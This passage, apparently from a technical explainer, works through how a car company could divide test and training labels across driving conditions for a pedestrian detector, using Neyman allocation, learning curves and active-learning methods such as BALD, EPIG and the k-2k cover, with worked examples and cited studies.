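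The team can also calculate the final division directly. After the purchase it will have 1,400 test labels, and Neyman allocation would give 447 of them to clear days. Clear days already have 800, so they get no more. The other three regions have 200 labels, and the 400 new ones will bring them to 600. Dividing the 600 in proportion to q × s, which is 0.044, 0.060 and 0.046 for the three regions, gives totals of 175, 241 and 184. Subtracting the labels they already have leaves 25, 196 and 179 to buy.

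The table compares this result with simpler rules. The last two columns give standard errors in percentage points.

| Rule for the 400 new labels | Clear day | Rainy day | Clear night | Rainy night | Deployment error | Rainy-night error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from an archive like the old set | 320 | 60 | 18 | 2 | 1.9 | 17 |
| Random, from deployment | 200 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0.94 | 6.8 |
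| Same number of new labels for each region | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.76 | 4.5 |
| Totals in proportion to deployment | 0 | 90 | 195 | 115 | 0.68 | 4.2 |
| Equal totals | 0 | 50 | 155 | 195 | 0.66 | 3.2 |
| Neyman allocation | 0 | 25 | 196 | 179 | 0.66 | 3.4 |

For the two random rules, the table shows the expected numbers and assumes that the team still analyses the labels by region. Random labelling from deployment does fairly badly because half the labels go to clear days, which have plenty. The last three rules all count the labels already held, and their results are nearly the same. The proportional and equal rules don't even need the error rates. (If neither rule can reach its target because a region already has too many labels, the other regions share the rest by the same rule.)

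Old labels count in full toward a region's total only if they are a random sample of that region as it occurs in deployment. If they cover only one narrow condition, the team should start that region's count from zero.

Equal totals work well here because rainy nights are a tenth of deployment and have a high error rate, but they can do badly when some regions are tiny. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of the language model GPT-5.5 on 8,000 exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence in its answers. With 200 labels, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true spreads. The groups differed greatly in size, so equal allocation put many labels in small groups that hardly affected the average.

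Proportional totals are a sound default when the team knows little about the error rates. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) explains that Neyman allocation may gain little if the spreads are similar across groups or poorly estimated. On one image collection, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to images on which the model was expected to be almost always right but its results varied considerably. On a collection of car photographs, it gained a lot because proportional allocation gave too many labels to images that the model rarely got wrong.

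A poor division makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for any fixed division, provided that every region has at least one label and the team chooses the examples within each region at random.

### Pilot rounds and minimum counts

The calculation above used the true error rates, which the team doesn't know. If the team uses observed rates instead, a region with no observed errors appears to have no spread, and Neyman allocation gives it no new labels.

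This could easily happen to the detector, which has a one-in-six chance of getting all five rainy-night test frames right. Suppose it does, and the observed error rates in the other regions equal the true ones. The team would then buy about 100 labels for rainy days, 300 for clear nights and none for rainy nights. It would report a deployment error of 4%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 5%, when the true figure is 7%. The real standard error would be 2.1 points, hardly lower than before the team bought the 400 labels.

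Neyman allocation can work with a rough estimate of a region's spread, as long as the estimate isn't zero. A simple safeguard is to add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to each small region before calculating its spread. For rainy nights, this turns zero errors in five into one in seven, or 14%. This estimate is less than half the true rate, but the team would still buy 146 rainy-night labels and get a standard error of 0.66 points.

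The team should also begin with a *pilot round*, a small first purchase of labels that it uses to plan the rest. The first 30 labels in the ideal plan go to rainy nights anyway, so a pilot of 30 rainy-night frames wastes no labels. With 35 rainy-night frames in total, the chance of seeing no errors is about 2.5% even if the true error rate is only 10%, and negligible if it is 30%. The other regions don't need a pilot because they already have at least 45 test labels each.

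Neyman allocation based on a very small pilot can be much less accurate than an equal split. Morikawa and colleagues simulated a model with five groups of inputs whose error rates ran from 2% to 35%. Dividing the labels equally gave a squared error about 1.4 to 1.5 times that of ideal Neyman allocation. Using spreads estimated from a small pilot gave 4 to 38 times the ideal error, depending on the budget. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a similar finding by Cai and Rafi (2024), that Neyman allocation estimated from a small pilot can be less precise than a balanced allocation.

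Morikawa and colleagues' method, TS-Neyman, allows for this uncertainty. Before each purchase, it randomly draws a plausible spread for every region, using a wide range for regions with few labels. It then buys the next label where the gain would be largest if those spreads were true. The method sometimes draws a large spread for a region with few labels, so it keeps returning to that region. In the same simulation, its squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. The method assumes that each label arrives before the team chooses the next region, but most teams order labels in batches and would have to recalculate after each batch.

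Liu and colleagues estimate the spreads without any labels. They ask a smaller language model each question ten times and measure how often its answers agree. To keep any group's allocation from falling close to zero, they add 0.75 to each estimated spread. An estimate cannot exceed 0.5, so the adjusted values lie between 0.75 and 1.25, which keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional. With 70 labels, the method reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random labelling from the same pool.

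Every region also needs a minimum number of test labels, whatever the formula gives. Morikawa and colleagues recommend such minimums because an allocation that optimises one average can neglect small groups that matter for fairness or safety. The minimum depends on the claim the team wants to make about the region. Ruling out an error rate of 10% at 95% confidence takes 29 labelled examples on which the model makes no errors, and ruling out 5% takes 59.

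### Learning curves for training labels

For training labels, the aim is the largest fall in deployment error for the money. A region's *learning curve* shows how its error falls as the team adds training labels. A common form is

error(n) = c + b × n^(−a),

where n is now the region's number of training labels. The constant c is the error that more labels cannot remove, and a and b describe how the rest shrinks. The team buys the next label in the region where q × [error(n) − error(n + 1)], divided by the cost of the label, is largest.

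Suppose the detector's curves have a = 1/2, so the removable part of the error halves each time the number of labels quadruples. The values of c below are also invented.

| Region | Training labels held | Current error | Error that labels can't remove | Fall in deployment error from the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 7,200 | 2% | 1.5% | 0.00002 points |
| Rainy day | 1,350 | 5% | 3% | 0.00015 points |
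| Clear night | 405 | 10% | 4% | 0.0015 points |
| Rainy night | 45 | 30% | 12% | 0.020 points |

If every label costs the same, the best division of the 600 training labels is 361 for rainy nights and 239 for clear nights. Deployment error would fall from 7.0% to about 5.6%. Labels drawn at random from deployment would lower it only to 6.2%.

The best division depends heavily on how much of the error can be removed. If darkness and water on the lens kept the error on rainy nights from falling below 25%, the best division would be 177 labels for rainy nights and 423 for clear nights. A high error rate alone is therefore a poor reason to buy training labels for a region.

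To fit the curves, the team trains the detector on, say, a quarter, a half and all of its training frames, and measures each region's error on frames held out from training. The held-out frames should come from the training part of the data, so that the final test labels stay independent. With only 45 rainy-night frames, the first curve for that region will be very uncertain, so the team should buy labels in rounds and refit the curves after each one.

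Slice Tuner was an early system of this kind. To estimate each region's learning curve, Tae and Whang trained models on ten random subsets of different sizes, gave more weight to the larger subsets and averaged five fitted curves. They shrank all regions together, so that each training run gave a point on every region's curve. This was 11 to 12 times faster than handling the regions separately and about as accurate. New data for one region can change the error in others, so they acquired data in batches and updated the curves after each batch. Their formula adds up the regions' losses without weighting them by frequency. A team that wants to minimise deployment error would need to multiply each loss by the region's share of deployment.

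The curves helped, but most of the improvement came from more data. On photographs of ten types of clothing, 3,000 new examples lowered the average loss from 0.472 to 0.355 when each type received the same number, and to 0.341 when Slice Tuner chose the numbers. In another test, each type started with only 30 examples and the curves were very noisy. After 500 more examples, the loss was 0.475 with Slice Tuner and 0.508 with equal numbers, so even rough curves were useful for deciding which types to favour.

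### A large test on driving data

In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) use a method called MOSAIC to apply regional curves to a network that plans a car's path from sensor data. In the larger of two experiments, they started with 1,000 ten-second driving clips and chose more from a pool of 31,539, divided by city into Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

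MOSAIC first ranks the clips in each city by the current model's score on them. It then makes two short pilot runs per city, which continue the model's training with 200 and 400 extra clips, and fits the curve

gain(n) = A × (1 − e^(−n/τ)).

In each city's predicted gain curve, A is the largest gain the city's clips can give, and τ sets how quickly the gain levels off. MOSAIC adds clips one at a time, always from the city with the largest predicted gain. It first chose only clips from Boston and Singapore. Pittsburgh's curve rose more slowly but for longer, and its clips made up most of the selection at 4,000 clips. MOSAIC chose almost no clips from Las Vegas until the other cities' curves had flattened.

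The driving score combines nine measures of safe and lawful driving, and the starting model scored 72.0. The table compares MOSAIC with random selection from the pool and with a method that picks clips as different as possible from those already chosen.

| Clips added | Random | Most different | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 84.3 |

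MOSAIC matched the score of 4,000 random clips with only 18% as many. The regional curves do not account for all of this saving. When Dimlioglu and colleagues switched off parts of the method in their smaller experiment, they found that the ranking within regions explained most of the gain up to 800 clips. The curves mattered more at larger budgets.

The ranking uses detailed annotations of every clip in the pool, which is also a problem for a team that has to pay for labels. The supplement to *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* tests three cheaper signals and finds that none reproduces the ranking closely. A labelling team could still use the regional curves, but shouldn't expect the full saving.

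MOSAIC also assumes that the gains from different cities can be added together. In the smaller experiment, this made its forecasts up to 1.5 points too high; at 800 clips, for example, it predicted 90.6 and the model scored 89.1. The pilot runs also take computing time, and MOSAIC was not the best method when computing was scarce. At the largest budget, it matched the best alternative with 16% less computing, even counting the pilot runs.

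### Labels that cost different amounts

A rainy-night label may cost more than a clear-day one because the team has to wait for the weather, pay for extra drives and have several people check each dark image. The cost c should include all of this. For test labels, Morikawa and colleagues give the adjusted Neyman rule, in which n is proportional to q × s/√c.

Suppose a rainy-night label costs four times as much as any other, and the team can afford 400 ordinary test labels. It should buy about 65 labels for rainy nights and 140 for clear nights. About two thirds of the money still goes to rainy nights. The standard error would be 0.83 points, compared with 0.66 when all labels cost the same.

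Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping on a Budget*, study unequal costs for models that predict conditions on the ground, such as soil quality or household consumption, from satellite images. Their simulations started from a survey of a few areas. Further labels in those areas were cheap, and labels elsewhere cost more because of travel and staff training. The surveyors had to choose all the new sites before seeing any labels, so they could not fit learning curves. Betti and colleagues instead assumed that error falls with the square root of the number of labels, and chose the sites that minimised

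½ × Σ (γ/√n_g) + ½ × 1/√n

within the budget. Here γ is a group's share of the population, n_g is its number of labels and n is the total. The first term rewards labels spread across groups, and the second rewards a large sample.

In Togo, the initial model explained 9% of the variation in a soil measurement. Spending a budget of 500 on extra labels raised this to 21% when Betti and colleagues formed the groups from similar images, and to 17% when they chose sites at random regardless of cost. Sampling more in the areas already surveyed gave 15%. Buying the cheapest labels first gave 6%, less than the initial model.

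The formula did not always give the best result. For household consumption in India with a budget of 1,000, random sites reached 26%, while the two versions of the formula reached 18% and 19%. Many of the differences were also smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The results are better evidence against buying only the cheapest labels than for this formula. They suggest that the car company would be wrong to spend its budget on easy daytime footage alone.

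### Frequency, harm or the worst region

So far every error has counted equally, which makes a region's weight its share of deployment. The team could instead weight errors by the harm they cause, or try to lower the error in the worst region. The table shows how each aim divides the 600 training labels, using the first set of learning curves and equal costs. The harm weights count an error on a wet road twice, as in the earlier ranking of regions.

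| Aim | Labels for clear nights | Labels for rainy nights | Clear-night error | Rainy-night error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors overall | 239 | 361 | 8.8% | 18.0% | 5.6% |
| Least harm | 120 | 480 | 9.3% | 17.3% | 5.6% |
| Best worst region | 0 | 600 | 10.0% | 16.8% | 5.7% |

Weighting by frequency serves the company if it wants the fewest errors across its fleet, and it serves people whose exposure is close to average, but it can neglect a rare condition in which errors are especially dangerous. Weighting by harm serves the people the car might injure. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) favour this approach in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, their proposal for adapting the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 to machine learning. They want higher-risk inputs better represented in the data so that the model makes fewer errors on them. They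 also note that even representative training data may contain too few safety-critical cases, because these are often rare.

Protecting the worst region helps people who spend much of their time in it, such as someone who walks home from a night shift in a rainy city. It makes everyone else only slightly worse off in this example, but the harm can be larger. Tae and Whang's formula includes a penalty for regions with above-average loss. In their clothing experiment, a strong penalty cut the largest gap between one type's loss and the overall loss from 0.40 to 0.22, but raised the average loss from 0.284 to 0.317. Five of the ten types received no new examples.

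The worst-region rule can also waste labels on a region where they barely reduce the error. If the lowest possible error on rainy nights were 25%, the rule would still put all 600 labels there and bring the error down only to about 26%. The error on clear nights would stay at 10%, although 423 labels could have lowered it to 8.2%.

Harm is the most defensible basis for dividing a pedestrian detector's training labels, because a missed pedestrian matters more when the car needs longer to stop. The same harm weights can guide how the test labels are divided. Multiplying each region's q × s by its harm weight would change the purchase to 69 labels for rainy days, 106 for clear nights and 225 for rainy nights, and would raise the standard error of deployment error only from 0.66 to 0.69 points. To protect people in the worst region, the company can set a maximum error rate for each region and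 buy enough test labels to check it.

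## Choosing training examples by active learning

If the pedestrian team divides its 600 training labels by harm, it will buy 480 for rainy nights and 120 for clear nights. It still has to choose which frames to label. Suppose its new recordings contain 20,000 rainy-night frames, many of them nearly identical or showing empty roads. The team could label 480 of them at random. In active learning, it would instead use the current detector, or the data it already holds, to look for frames that would reduce the error more than a random sample would.

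### The active-learning loop

Active learning usually repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on all the training labels collected so far.
2. Score every example in the pool with an acquisition function.
3. Label the examples with the highest scores.
4. Add them to the training set, and start again unless the budget has run out.

Labelling one example per round makes the best use of each score, but it is slow, so teams usually work in batches. The pedestrian team might label 80 rainy-night frames in each of six rounds. The 80 highest-scoring frames may all come from the same few seconds of video, and once the team has labelled one of them, the others add little. The team can avoid this by taking at most one frame from each short stretch.

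Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, give a more general remedy that builds each batch one example at a time. After each choice, their method guesses a label by sampling from the model's predicted probabilities, updates the model with it and scores the pool again. It keeps ten sets of guessed labels in parallel and adds up their scores. Once the batch is complete, people label it and the method discards the guessed labels. In a test on selected data sets, batches of 20 chosen this way mostly matched the results of choosing and labelling one example at a time.

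### Uncertainty sampling, core-set selection and BALD

*Uncertainty sampling* labels the examples on which the model is least sure. A common measure is the entropy of the predicted probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 50%, and falls to zero when the model is certain. Suppose the team trains four versions of the detector on the same labels, each from a different random starting point. The table gives their predicted probabilities of a pedestrian for four invented frames. The last column is explained below.

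| Frame | Four predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape too blurred to identify | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Person under an umbrella, rainy night | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| View from inside a car wash | 90%, 10%, 90%, 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Person on an unlit road, rainy night | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 5% | 0.29 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling gives the first three frames the same score. But a labeller could only guess at the blurred shape, and a label for the car wash would be of little use on the road. The fourth frame gets the lowest score, although all four versions miss the pedestrian. Uncertainty sampling can therefore skip a sparse region where the model is confidently wrong. The overconfident robot classifier that Gu and Easwaran tested would have had this problem.

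*Core-set selection*, which Sener and Savarese proposed in 2018, uses the distances between examples instead of the model's predictions. It chooses which examples to label so that no example in the pool is far from a labelled one. A simple procedure finds the pool example farthest from its nearest labelled example, labels it, and repeats. This could find the unlit road if the features separate lit roads from unlit ones. But the method ignores how common an input is in deployment, so a single car-wash frame unlike anything else in the pool would be among its first selections.

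*BALD*, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, measures how much a label is expected to reveal about the model's parameters. It needs several plausible versions of the model, such as the four detectors:

BALD(x) = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

For the umbrella frame, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47, so the score is 0.53. The blurred shape scores zero because every version assigns equal probability to both labels, so its label would not favour one version over another. This improves on uncertainty sampling, but the umbrella and the car wash still have equal scores because the formula does not take deployment into account.

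### How BALD can do worse than random labelling

Information about a model's parameters can be useless for the predictions that matter. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, prove this with a model that fits a smooth curve. The goal is to predict the curve between 0 and 1, but the labels are at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, there are more labels, and they lie farther from this interval. Their total information about the curve grows without limit, while their information about any point between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

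They also tested BALD on an artificial problem with two input variables and two classes. The input distribution had heavy tails, so a few inputs lay far from the rest. Each of the 100 runs started with four labels and continued to 50. With a pool of 100,000 inputs, BALD was far less accurate than random labelling from the same pool, and its accuracy fell as the pool grew. The pool and the test inputs came from the same distribution, so a mismatch with deployment could not have caused this.

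The cause was the growing number of extreme inputs. An earlier paper, *Test Distribution—Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021), shows a simple regression problem in which the BALD score keeps rising with distance from the labelled data. A larger pool contains more distant points, and BALD selects them. For the car company, a larger archive would contain more frames recorded in car washes, with leaves on the lens, or while a mechanic was fitting the camera.

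Removing such frames in advance is difficult. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that an input that is rare in deployment can still share features with common inputs, so its label may be useful. They also cite a 2021 study by Karamcheti and colleagues of models that answer questions about images. In that study, BALD did no better than random labelling on an uncurated pool and outperformed it only after substantial curation.

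### The k-2k cover

*Active Nearest Neighbors in Changing Environments* (Berlind and Urner, 2015) compares the labelled development inputs with an unlabelled deployment sample, whereas the methods above score the pool without using deployment data. The paper's algorithm selects a deployment input for labelling only if too few of its neighbours have labels.

The procedure pools the labelled inputs and the deployment sample. For each deployment input, it finds the 2k nearest inputs in this combined set, counting the input itself. If fewer than k of them have labels, it requests a label for the input, which then counts as labelled when the procedure checks the rest. At the end, every input either has a label or has at least k labelled inputs among its 2k nearest neighbours. Berlind and Urner call such a labelled set a *k-2k cover*.

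In this example, k = 2, so each input needs two labels among its four nearest neighbours. A single feature measures how dark and wet a frame is. The labelled frames are at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the deployment frames are at 2.4, 5.1, 7, 8.1 and 9.

| Deployment frame | Four nearest, including itself | Labelled among them | Request a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.4, 2, 3, 1 | 3 | No |
| 5.1 | 5.1, 4, 7, 3 | 2 | No |
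| 7 | 7, 8.1, 5.1, 9 | 0 | Yes |
| 8.1 | 8.1, 9, 7, 5.1 | 1 (the frame at 7) | Yes |
| 9 | 9, 8.1, 7, 5.1 | 2 (the frames at 7 and 8.1) | No |

The team buys two labels instead of five. It can order both at once, because the rule uses only the frames' positions, not their labels or the detector's predictions.

The same rule shows where the pedestrian team would buy labels. The team has 9,000 training frames and, say, 2,000 unlabelled deployment frames. If the features separate the four regions and the frames are evenly mixed within each, a typical neighbourhood in each region has the following labelled share.

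| Region | Training frames | Deployment frames | Share with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 7,200 | 1,000 | 88% |
| Rainy day | 1,350 | 400 | 77% |
| Clear night | 405 | 400 | 50% |
| Rainy night | 45 | 200 | 18% |

The rule would select roughly 80 rainy-night frames for labelling, enough to bring the labelled share there to about half. It would also select some clear-night frames from places where unlabelled ones happen to cluster. The number selected depends on the size of the deployment sample. With 20,000 deployment frames, all four regions would have more unlabelled frames than labelled ones, and the rule would select thousands. The team should therefore set the sample size to the largest number of labels it is willing to buy.

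Kpotufe and Martinet extend the method so that the team does not have to choose k. They build a set of labels that is a k-2k cover for a series of values of k, each double the last. To classify an input, the method tries these values in increasing order. It attaches a margin of about 1/√k to each estimate and stops when the resulting intervals no longer overlap, which suggests that the neighbours have become too different from the input. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error falls at the best possible rate without requiring a measure of how thinly the development data cover deployment.

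They also prove when the procedure will request no labels at all. With high probability, this happens if

n_dev^(d/(d + γ)) ≥ C × n_dep,

where n_dev is the number of development labels, n_dep is the size of the deployment sample, d is the dimension of the deployment inputs and γ is the transfer exponent. The constant C depends on the problem. The proof also assumes that deployment inputs are not too concentrated around any one point.

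If γ is 0, the development set only has to be a fixed number of times larger than the deployment sample. If γ and d are both 2, the exponent is one half, so with a million development labels, the procedure is guaranteed to request no more labels only if the deployment sample is no larger than about 1,000, ignoring the constant. By the error bound given earlier, those million labels reduce the error about as much as 10,000 deployment labels would. For deployment samples between 1,000 and 10,000, the procedure may therefore request labels that reduce the error very little. If γ is infinite, the guarantee never applies.

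The k-2k cover has the advantage over core-set selection that a single strange frame does not trigger a request if most of its nearest neighbours have labels, however far away those neighbours are. It also does not depend on the detector's confidence, so it can find the unlit roads. Its weakness is that it relies on distances, which are only as good as the features. It also requests labels in regions where the detector already makes no mistakes. Berlind and Urner report that their algorithm corrected for data-set bias in image classification. Its guarantees are for nearest-neighbour classifiers, so a team with a neural network can use the cover to choose frames but does not get the guarantees.

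### Expected predictive information gain

Bickford Smith and colleagues replace BALD with the *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG). It measures how much a candidate's label is expected to reveal about the label of a random deployment input. MacKay had proposed a closely related score in 1992. If x is the candidate, with label y, and x* is a deployment input, with label y*, then

EPIG(x) = average over x* of Σ p(y, y*) × log₂ [p(y, y*) / (p(y) × p(y*))].

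The sum covers every combination of the two labels. If the labels are independent, p(y, y*) equals p(y) × p(y*) and the information is zero. The score rises as the model's predictions link the two labels more strongly.

To estimate EPIG for a candidate, a team can follow these steps:

1. Draw a number of inputs from the deployment sample. They do not need labels.
2. Obtain several plausible versions of the model. These can be separately trained networks, the trees of a random forest, or repeated runs of one network with random units switched off.
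3. With each version, predict the candidate's label and the label of each deployment input.
4. For each deployment input, multiply the two predicted probabilities within each version, then average the products over the versions. This gives p(y, y*). Average the separate predictions to get p(y) and p(y*).
5. Put these into the formula, and average the results over the deployment inputs.

Return to the four detectors and suppose that, for another rainy-night frame from deployment, they predict 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. These match their predictions for the umbrella frame. The probability that both frames contain a pedestrian is

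(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 4 = 0.41.

The probability that neither does is also 0.41, and each of the two mixed combinations has a probability of 0.09. If the labels were unrelated, all four combinations would have a probability of 0.25. The formula gives 0.32 bits of information. For the car-wash frame, every combination has a probability of exactly 0.25, so labelling it would provide no information about the deployment frame.

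If a tenth of deployment is frames like this one, and the detectors agree on everything else, the umbrella frame has an EPIG of 0.032 bits and the car-wash frame has zero. A clear-night frame equally informative about clear nights would score 0.064 bits, because clear nights are twice as common. A team that cares about harm can instead draw the deployment inputs in proportion to their harm weights. If it has already set a budget for rainy nights, it can draw them from rainy nights only.

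EPIG does not help with the person on the unlit road. All four detectors agree on that frame, so its EPIG score is zero, and the k-2k cover is more likely to select it. EPIG also takes more computation than BALD because it compares each candidate with every deployment input. Hu and Mussmann note that the computation grows with the square of the number of classes, but this is not a serious problem for the pedestrian detector, which has only two.

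EPIG worked well with the pool of 100,000 inputs on the artificial problem where BALD had failed. Bickford Smith and colleagues then compared the two methods on three public data sets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), containing telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings. They used random forests and neural networks and acquired up to 300 labels. EPIG did clearly better than BALD in some cases and about the same in others. The pool differed from the target data only for the telescope readings.

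Their largest tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in three versions:

- In the first, the pool and the target data contained all ten digits equally often.
- In the second, the digits 0 to 4 made up only 9% of the pool but half of the target data.
- In the third, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, but these made up only a fifth of the pool.

EPIG was more accurate than BALD and random selection from the pool in all three, and its lead over BALD was largest in the third.

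These results assumed access to inputs from the target distribution. Bickford Smith and colleagues repeated the tests with less information. In one set of runs, they knew only how common each digit was in the target data and resampled the pool to match, using the model's predictions. In another, they knew nothing about the target and used random inputs from the pool instead. EPIG still performed well in both. That is encouraging for a team with a poor deployment sample, but the pools contained every kind of digit the model would be given, so the tests do not show that EPIG would work if the pool had no examples of unlit roads.

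### Other ways to use a deployment sample

*Transductive* active learning aims at a fixed set of inputs instead of a distribution. MacKay's 1992 score does this by averaging the information gained about each input in a chosen set. Kirsch and colleagues also examine a joint version, which starts from the BALD score and subtracts the information that would still be unknown if the team had labels for the whole set. This leaves the part that bears on those inputs. The approach suits cases where the inputs of interest cannot be labelled. Their example is a model of protein structure, where the proteins of interest may be complex human ones but only simpler proteins are easy to crystallise and measure.

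A team can also reuse the classifier that separates development inputs from deployment inputs, multiplying each frame's uncertainty by the density ratio it estimates. With the ratios from the pedestrian example, the person on the unlit road would score 0.29 × 20, or about 5.7. No clear-night frame can score that high, because those frames have a ratio of 4.44 and entropy cannot exceed 1. The density ratio therefore partly makes up for the detector's false confidence. Frames found only in the archive, such as those recorded while the camera was being fitted, would have ratios near zero.

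The ratios have the same weaknesses here as before, so the team should cap the largest ones. It should also retrain the classifier after each round, because the new labels make some regions less sparse. Zhao, Liu and colleagues observe in *Active Learning under Label Shift* (2021) that earlier methods for active learning under shift mostly relied on heuristics or assumed covariate shift. The guarantee they cite for covariate shift requires knowing the true importance weights in advance, which the pedestrian team does not.

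### Comparing active learning with random labelling

An active-learning method can easily beat random labelling if the random examples come from a pool that matches the target data poorly. In the second MNIST test, about 91% of random labels would go to the digits 5 to 9, which made up only half of the target data. In the third, about four fifths would go to digits absent from the target data. Random labelling from the target distribution would have been harder to beat. Only the first test, where the pool matched the target, shows that EPIG can beat random labelling of deployment data.

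In *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026) examined the role of the pool by varying its share of images with defects from 5% to 100%. They separately varied the share in the test data. Their networks marked diseased areas on potato leaves and defects on steel plates. The methods selected 860 of the 4,300 images in each pool over ten rounds. Success was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the network marks.

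Active learning's gain over random labelling depended mainly on how rare defects were in the pool. On the potato images, uncertainty sampling raised the F1 score by 0.344 when 5% of the pool had defects, but by only 0.008 when all of it did. Core-set selection raised it by 0.324 and 0.015, respectively. In the 5% pool, uncertainty sampling found about three quarters of the defective images by labelling a fifth of the pool. The steel images showed the same pattern with smaller gains. When the potato images were shrunk instead of cut into pieces, active learning had no advantage by the last round.

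The mismatch between the pool and the test data hardly changed these gains, but it greatly lowered every method's scores. When all the pool images had defects but only 5% of the test images did, the F1 score on the potato data fell by about half under both uncertainty sampling and random labelling. Part of this fall occurred because false alarms on healthy images lower F1 more when defects are rare. In a smaller check with a different network and training loss, active learning's advantage narrowed as the mismatch grew.

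Combes and colleagues changed only how often defects occurred. They did not remove any kind of defect from the pool, so their result does not show that active learning works when a region is missing. It does suggest that active learning would help the pedestrian team if pedestrians are rare in the rainy-night frames. If only 5% of those frames contain a pedestrian, 480 random frames will include about 24 that do, and uncertainty sampling would probably find more.

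Zhao and colleagues found a stronger effect of label shift. Their example is a bird classifier for New York whose developers label pictures from the internet, where the mix of species is different. Their method first divides each batch equally among the predicted species and picks the most uncertain pictures of each. It then uses importance weights to correct the remaining difference from deployment. In some of their tests on digits and small photographs, their method beat random labelling but ordinary active learning did not. The pool in those tests had the same mix of classes as deployment, so labelling at random from the pool was equivalent to labelling at random from deployment. Their method needed up to 60% fewer labels than ordinary active learning, but active learning as a whole became less effective under strong shift.

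Better features can matter more than a better acquisition function. Ashouritaklimi and Rainforth (2026), in *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools*, used pools full of irrelevant material. Their tasks included telling 5s from 6s in a pool made up mostly of pictures of clothing, recognising five kinds of object among pictures of many other things, and finding fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They first trained a network on the pool without labels, then either kept its features fixed or updated them regularly with the new labels. The table gives the final accuracy, including when the examples to label were drawn at random from the pool.

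| Features and selection | Digits | Objects | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, random | 92.8% | 74.6% | 74.7% |
| Fixed, EPIG | 98.5% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| Updated, random | 96.2% | 77.1% | 81.7% |
| Updated, EPIG | 99.6% | 80.9% | 83.2% |

On the X-rays, updating the features raised the accuracy of random labelling by 7 points. Using EPIG instead of random labelling then added only 1.5 points. Features learned without labels can reflect differences irrelevant to the task, such as bones and implants, and those features also make the acquisition scores worse. Selection mattered more on the digits, where random labelling found only 31 of the wanted digits in 500 labels and EPIG with updated features found 206.

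Hu and Mussmann made a broader comparison, on 11 data sets of images, text and tabular data with three labelling budgets. All the methods used a simple classifier on fixed features, which for images and text came from large pretrained models. For each pair of methods, they counted how often one was significantly better than the other. The table shows each method's win rate minus its loss rate, summed over the seven other methods in the comparison, so the highest possible score is 7. The table omits a simplified version of their own method.

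| Method | Wins minus losses | Best or tied for best |
|---|---|---|
| EPIG with guessed labels | +3.04 | 88% |
| GALAXY | +1.92 | 73% |
| Uncertainty sampling | +1.56 | 71% |
| BADGE | −0.95 | 39% |
| Random labelling from the pool | −1.08 | 36% |
| GLISTER | −3.07 | 27% |
| Core-set selection | −4.03 | 29% |

The top method is Hu and Mussmann's own, and they did not correct the significance tests for the large number of comparisons. They turned most of the image and text tasks into finding one class among many, which made that class rare and probably favoured active learning. Even so, random labelling did better than two of the published methods. They also cite two broad comparisons from 2024, by Zhang and colleagues and by Werner and colleagues, in which simple methods such as uncertainty sampling often did as well as Bayesian ones or better.

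The rankings also change from one study to another, so a team cannot rely on a method just because it did best on someone else's data. Core-set selection did well on the potato images but came last here. GALAXY, which selects examples near the boundary between the classes, came second here but was worse than random labelling in about half of the configurations tested by Combes and colleagues, mostly where defects were not rare.

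None of these studies compares active learning with the pedestrian team's most obvious alternative, which is to fix the number of labels for each region and draw frames at random within each one. The learning curves from the previous section show roughly how much active learning could add beyond that. The last row gives the result if each actively chosen label were worth 1.5 random ones.

| How the team chooses 600 training labels | Expected rainy-night labels | Rainy-night error |
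|---|---|---|
| Random, from an archive like the old set | 3 | 29.4% |
| Random, from deployment | 60 | 23.8% |
| Fixed numbers by region, random within each | 480 | 17.3% |
| Fixed numbers by region, active learning within each | 480 | 16.4% |

Choosing the right region brings most of the improvement. Active learning adds a further 0.9 points, which would be too small a gain for the team to detect. If the team also divides its test labels by harm, it will have 230 for rainy nights, and its estimate of the error there will have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

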